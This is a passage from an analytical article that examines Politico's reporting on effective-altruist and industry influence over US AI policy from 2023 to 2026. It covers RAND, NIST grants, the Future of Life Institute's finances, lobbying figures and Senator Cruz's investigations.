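RAND's openness about its donors is easier to criticise. Alstott testified to senators that RAND was nonpartisan and described its research centres for the government, but he did not mention Open Philanthropy, which had made its April gift five months earlier. According to a standard footnote, RAND discloses who funds its published research, and testimony is not a research publication.

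### The lawmakers' letter

On 26 December Bordelon reported that Congress had warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) over an AI grant to RAND. Biden's order required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. The agency had set up an AI Safety Institute in November and planned to pay outside organisations for research.

The warning was a letter of 14 December from six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, led by its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not gone through correction by outside experts, as Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported. They also said researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They asked NIST to brief the committee's staff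 on how it would award grants, and told it to put scientific merit and transparency first. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* quoted Politico's report that they also chastised NIST for failing to announce a competitive process.

Bordelon's headline, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, attributed the warning to Congress, but the letter came from six members of a committee. The think tank was RAND, which the letter did not name, and the letter did not mention a grant to it. DailyAI noticed, however, that where the lawmakers criticised research that others could not reproduce or had not properly reviewed, they linked to a RAND report on AI and biological attacks, so they clearly had RAND's work in mind.

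Lawmakers from both parties sent the letter a day before Bordelon's article on RAND and the executive order appeared, so the article cannot have prompted it. Their quoted objections concern the quality of the science, not Moskovitz or effective altruism. The letter is therefore separate evidence of a doubt much like the one Suresh Venkatasubramanian had expressed in October, when he asked what the predictions of catastrophe were based on.

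The signers still wanted the institute to succeed. On 22 February 2024 Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who had both signed the letter, joined Lofgren in asking for another $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). In March Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would get up to $10 million. Lucas's committee later approved a bill to establish a centre for research on AI and its safety (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*).

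The grant was still uncertain in March 2024, when VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* called it "potential". Chowdhury had told VentureBeat the month before that the institute was an "unfunded mandate", which helps explain NIST's interest in outside partners. An agency that cannot afford enough experts has much the same reason to turn to RAND as a senator has to take a Horizon fellow.

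### Effective altruists as a community

In *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, which Politico published on 30 December, Bordelon turned to the culture of the effective altruism movement and its arrival in the capital's policy circles.

Shared culture can be some evidence of influence, because people who share beliefs and friends may hire one another and repeat one another's arguments without any donor asking them to. After reading the RAND article, VentureBeat's reporter looked for such ties and found many. Anthropic's security chief helped run a book club for effective altruists interested in information security. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The marriage is relevant to how independent Open Philanthropy was of Anthropic, but the book club is almost no evidence of how officials came to write section 4.

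Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. If he is right, a reporter could link almost any adviser the White House might have chosen to the movement, whatever the advice. But critics could also worry that when most specialists come from one community, officials may mistake its assumptions for the settled view of experts. An unnamed policy expert told VentureBeat that policy people tended not to think of AI as a field with ideological agendas, and that "they are wrong".

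In a 2017 speech to effective altruists, later quoted by Fox News, Matheny encouraged them to take government jobs and said that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". RAND's spokesperson said that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and valued a wide range of views. The speech shows that he meant effective altruists to have influence in government, and a stated plan like this is better evidence than a shared culture. But the speech cannot show whether they changed a particular decision, and a speech urging environmentalists or libertarians to join the government would sound much the same.

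The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the harshest view of Politico's coverage, calling it "Some sort of ongoing slanderous crusade" in the contents list of his newsletter *AI #45*. Slander requires a false statement, though, and RAND's replies in December had objected to Bordelon's tone and to how large a role he gave RAND, but did not dispute his account of the grants and jobs.

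## 2024 to 2026: the Future of Life Institute, industry lobbying and the political use of the reporting

In 2024 Bordelon turned from fellows and think tanks to groups that campaign and lobby openly. In March he wrote about the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a conservative research group's directory of nonprofits, gives that figure in its entry *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, which cites Bordelon's article. The institute's total revenue in the year before the gift was $482,479.

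### Buterin's gift

The institute ended up with less than the tokens' nominal value of $665.8 million. It reported revenue of $549.5 million for 2021, and Buterin has said that it realised about $500 million. The $116 million gap between the nominal value and the reported revenue probably reflects a fall in the tokens' price before the institute sold them, since a nonprofit records donated assets at their value when it receives them and then deducts any loss on the sale. Buterin's lower figure may be rounded. The institute held assets of $537.1 million at the end of 2021, after spending $16.1 million that year.

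Politico's headline, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, therefore overstated what the institute could spend by between a fifth and a third. This hardly weakens the story, because a group that had never taken in more than $3.3 million in a year had suddenly become one of the richest nonprofits in AI policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" and says he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". When asked about its donors, the institute says they do not decide its policies. Buterin publicly distanced himself from the institute in March 2026, which fits that answer fairly well, since a donor who could direct the institute would have had less reason to do so.

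The institute makes one exception, for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given it money and sits on its five-member board. It refuses donations from Anthropic and every other AI company, but that ban doesn't cover directors' investments, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which Moskovitz also joined. The institute relies on a conflict-of-interest policy to address such investments.

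Buterin's money has also become harder to trace. The institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which are on the German parliament's lobbying register, show that it spent $46.2 million and had only $5.7 million in assets at the end of the year. Almost all of that year's income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute's website attributes the money to "funds functioning as an endowment". Most of what remains of the gift is therefore probably at Lightcone and not on the institute's balance sheet.

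InfluenceWatch also cites Bordelon's article for critics' claim that the limits the institute wanted on open-source models would make it difficult for start-ups to compete. Developers publish these models for anyone to run and modify. The critics' argument resembles Deborah Raji's objection to licensing but is stronger, because a small firm that could never afford to train an advanced model may still build its product on a published one. The case for limits is that a developer cannot recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous.

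The Future of Life Institute has its own fortune and is better counted as a separate funder from Open Philanthropy, though the two share a cause and someone reading the whole series could easily take the institute for part of Moskovitz's network. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* denies any affiliation with effective altruism. InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge, which it calls an effective altruism group, among the institute's past donors, but it also lists Elon Musk's foundation.

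### Safety groups and industry lobbyists

In February 2024 Bordelon reported that two other nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. According to an extract from his *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Critics told him the lobbying was a "smokescreen to head off regulation and competition".

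It is odd to accuse the Center for AI Policy of heading off regulation, because it had drafted a bill to create a federal agency that could declare an emergency, seize the weights of advanced models and halt their development altogether. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, a conservative opinion piece published in The Federalist in April 2024, expressed alarm at the bill but called it unlikely to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been the first companies to come under the agency. The critics may have meant that debate about extinction crowds out rules on today's products, but that is a complaint about what Congress pays attention to, and it doesn't show that the bill was a cover for avoiding regulation.

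Bordelon's May article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described the opposing lobby. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that also included Nvidia, some smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

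Bordelon cited two House members as evidence that the campaign was working. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before legislating. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House AI task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

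An effective altruist who posted extracts from the article on the movement's forum complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious", but the extracts don't support this. Bordelon called the companies' campaign an "influence web" and wrote that it had already caused key lawmakers to soften their rhetoric. That is a more direct claim of influence than any in the accounts of his Horizon article.

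It is also hard to prove. Lieu was asking much the same question that Suresh Venkatasubramanian had asked about predictions of catastrophe, and a legislator could think of it without help from IBM. Obernolte is a better example, because he had had the conversations, but a Republican may dislike licences without being lobbied. He also did not give up on regulating the most advanced models. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft framework of almost 270 pages for governing them, according to Transformer.

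### What the lobbying figures leave out

Companies and nonprofits must report how much they spend lobbying Congress. The safety groups' figures here are older than the companies', but the difference in scale is clear.

| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $26 million | Transformer |
| Google | 2025 | $16.5 million | Transformer |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 2025 | $6 million | Transformer |
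| Center for AI Policy | October to December 2023 | close to $100,000 | Bordelon |
| Center for AI Safety | October to December 2023 | close to $100,000 | Bordelon |

At that rate the two nonprofits together would have spent about $800,000 in a year, roughly a thirtieth of Meta's total. Meta's total covers all its lobbying, though, while the nonprofits lobbied on only one subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists whose work included AI that year, up from 1,332 in 2022. David Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) noted that most of them worked for corporate interests.

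The companies that build the most advanced models are catching up with the older tech giants in lobbying spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

Lobbying reports are a poor guide to the safety side's spending because most of its money goes elsewhere. Horizon's fellowships and Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND don't count as lobbying. The Future of Life Institute gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025 and spent another $5.8 million on marketing and communications. It has also paid for 30 media projects about AI safety since starting a programme for them in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nearly all of the institute's 2025 spending is absent from lobbying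 reports. The total was more than Meta and Google together spent on federal lobbying, though the comparison is uneven because more than half of the institute's money went out as grants.

The companies also have influence that lobbying totals do not measure. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Donald Shaw (2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin at the industry's expense. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. The trip was much shorter than a year-long fellowship, but the companies lobbying on the bill hosted it themselves.

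Election money has since outgrown either side's lobbying spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. A Lonsdale family fund also supports Horizon, so the two camps' donors partly overlap. On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger oversight of AI, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic provided $20 million of this, which a spokesman said was only for educating the public about AI policy.

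Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's gift to Public First Action is enough to make that untrue. Public First Action does not name its donors, and the public knows about the gift because Anthropic announced it. Open Philanthropy was much easier to investigate because it published its grants.

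### Ted Cruz's letters

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the most prominent political use of Bordelon's articles. On 1 July 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote to four agencies about staff on loan from outside organisations. Citing Bordelon's October 2023 article, he said in his letter to the Commerce Department, published by the committee, that critics had "raised reasonable concerns" about AI fellows shaping policy for their organisations' funders. He also cited the article in his letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department.

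Cruz took his more specific allegations from other reporters. He cited a March 2024 New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. His material on Eric Schmidt came from Alex Thompson's earlier reporting for Politico. He also argued that Biden's order would protect established AI companies, citing a January 2024 article by Bordelon and Mohar Chatterjee on the campaign against the order.

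Cruz went well beyond these sources when he concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. Moskovitz had left Facebook years earlier, and Schmidt no longer ran Google. The press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, even raised the possibility that agencies had temporarily hired "Big Tech AI employees", whereas Bordelon had reported that a foundation was paying for the fellows.

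The evidence that agencies had relied on fellows was also thin. Cruz pointed out that the agencies had met all of the order's deadlines for its first 180 days while hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and asked who had done the work. Existing staff could have done it, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the letter. But he also requested each temporary worker's title, office, duties and written agreement, which would have shown how many fellows there were and what they worked on. Axios predicted a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November, which they did.

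In a letter to Jason Matheny about RAND on 13 September, Cruz relied much more heavily on Bordelon. Bordelon's December 2023 article was his main source for RAND's part in the executive order. In the letter, which is also on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI and cited Bordelon's February 2024 article. The description is wrong, because a donor's shares in a company do not make his foundation part of it.

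Cruz then added an accusation Bordelon had not made, that RAND had helped the government censor social media and that Biden's order would extend the censorship to AI. He pointed to RAND's contracts for research on misinformation. Raji, one of the critics Bordelon had quoted, wanted policymakers to spend less time on extinction and more on problems such as misinformation, which is what Cruz feared they would do.

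In November Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, for failing to register as a foreign agent. His letter to the attorney general makes a similar claim about outsiders steering American AI policy but does not cite Bordelon. Cruz relied on the centre's own annual report and its work with the British government. The centre told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required.

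### The conservative press and the 2026 documents

The first conservative outlets to take up the story, The New American and the Daily Caller News Foundation, credited Politico. Their accounts of the October 2023 article repeat its reporting and add no new evidence. The Federalist's April 2024 piece names neither Bordelon nor Politico. It refers to effective altruists' "infiltration" of government and opens with a different event, the public appointment of former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano to lead AI safety work at the standards agency NIST.

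The Washington Examiner's reporter looked up where fellows had gone for a 2025 article on Horizon, and put questions to Horizon and Senator Banks. Horizon replied that its fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization". But the article also reused Tim Stretton's remark about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", in the same words that The New American had taken from Bordelon two years earlier. It didn't mention Politico, so a reader would reasonably think that Stretton's criticism was new.

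In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published a more substantial article, based on its documents about Benjamin Buchanan's move from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the Biden White House. The documents show that Matheny, who was by then in the White House, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. They are evidence independent of Bordelon's reporting, and the article mentions neither him nor Politico. One sentence does draw on him indirectly, because it quotes Cruz's line about "reasonable concerns", for which Cruz had cited Bordelon.

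They are good evidence that Matheny hired someone he knew from an organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy, but much weaker evidence that the donor bought a policy. Taxpayers also ended up paying for Buchanan's time, whereas foundations cover the salaries of some fellows.

The newspaper connected Buchanan to Anthropic through the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which he helped design. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions in 2025, after Buchanan had helped create them, and its support does not show that it helped write them.

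Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied" with the law and the ethics rules, and that he took orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. Nothing in the documents contradicts him. The better question about this appointment is whether Matheny should have looked beyond his old think tank, and Buchanan's reply does not address it.

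By 2026 opponents of AI regulation were making much larger claims about the same donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post column about a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The report put Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at the centre of a network of "doomers" that had already spent $5.9 billion. That total probably includes giving unrelated to AI, since Moskovitz and Tuna have long funded global health work. Bordelon's figures are far more useful for judging influence over AI policy because they were for particular grants to named groups.

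Others have extended the argument from Washington to the states. The Washington Examiner reported in *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* that two safety groups had hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other. A spokesman for one group said the public overwhelmingly supported "responsible guardrails on AI" in every state where the group worked.

In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Washington Examiner columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the regulations and so never needed to capture them. Sam Altman's call for licensing in 2023 and Anthropic's $20 million in 2026 give his view some support. But Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz were fighting strict rules in the same period, so Carney's description fits at most part of the industry.
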